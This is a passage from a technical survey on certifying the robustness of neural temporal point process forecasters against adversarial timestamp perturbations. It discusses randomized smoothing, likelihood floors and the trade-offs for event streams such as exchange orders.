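Yoon and colleagues tested this on DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster for regularly sampled series, using data such as exchange rates and road traffic. In most cases smoothing reduced the errors under moderate and strong attacks, though it sometimes increased them slightly under weak ones. Training on noisy data without smoothing often helped more, but it doesn't come with a proof of robustness. Combining the two usually worked best under strong attacks. They also used smoothing to protect forecasts against a false observation added at the end of a series, which resembles a fake order. However, the time of the added observation is fixed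 in a regular series, whereas an attacker can also choose the time in an event sequence.

### What is missing for neural point processes

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published certificate for a neural point process, though one may exist under another name. The closest work is probably by Wang and colleagues, who describe a way to turn their layer's state into an intensity with an exact likelihood. They prove that the state is stable but do not extend the proof to the likelihood or test the resulting model's robustness.

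The likelihood is hard to certify because the logarithm of the intensity has no lower limit. Even if a certificate guarantees that an attack changes the intensity by at most 0.1, the intensity could fall from 0.1001 to 0.0001, which lowers its logarithm by 6.9. The standard remedy is to keep the intensity above a positive floor $\mu_{\min}$, as *Nonparametric Hawkes Processes* (2018) does in a proof about classical models. The logarithm then changes by at most $1/\mu_{\min}$ times as much as the intensity. With a floor of 0.2, a change of 0.1 in the intensity changes the logarithm by at most 0.5. The integral of the intensity in the likelihood needs a limit too, because an intensity error of 0.1 over a wait of ten units changes the integral by 1.

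Two predicted distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance but give the true event time very different likelihoods. If a model places almost all its probability in a very narrow spike, moving the spike by 0.01 produces a distribution only 0.01 away from the original but can make the true time extremely improbable. The flexible densities that Mehrtens and colleagues fitted to retweet times can form such spikes.

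Waiting times may also violate the conditions of Yoon and colleagues, who require something like a bounded mean and variance. In the Recurrent Marked Temporal Point Process, the intensity between events can decay towards zero. If it starts at 1 and decays as $\exp(-\text{elapsed time})$, there is a 37% chance that the next event never happens, so the expected wait is infinite.

Most of these difficulties can be avoided by asking about a narrower quantity, such as the probability of an event within the next hour, which always lies between 0 and 1. The theorem of Yoon and colleagues applies to any function of a fixed number of inputs, including one that sorts noisy timestamps before they are passed to a network. For a yes-or-no outcome, their bound on $L$ is never more than about $0.4/\sigma$, even if the network's output jumps when two events swap order. When $\sigma$ is half an hour, $L$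 is at most 0.8 per hour, so an attacker who moves timestamps by a total of six minutes can change the probability by at most 8 percentage points.

The limit on recognising order still applies. With $L = 0.8$, the smoothed model can't separate two orderings by a margin of 0.1 unless the events are nearly four minutes apart. That might be acceptable for a hospital forecasting admissions, but it would lose almost everything of interest in a stream of exchange orders. Reducing the noise would weaken the guarantee in proportion. The certificate also wouldn't cover added events, and the deletion method that does would need a model that can forecast from a tenth of the history.
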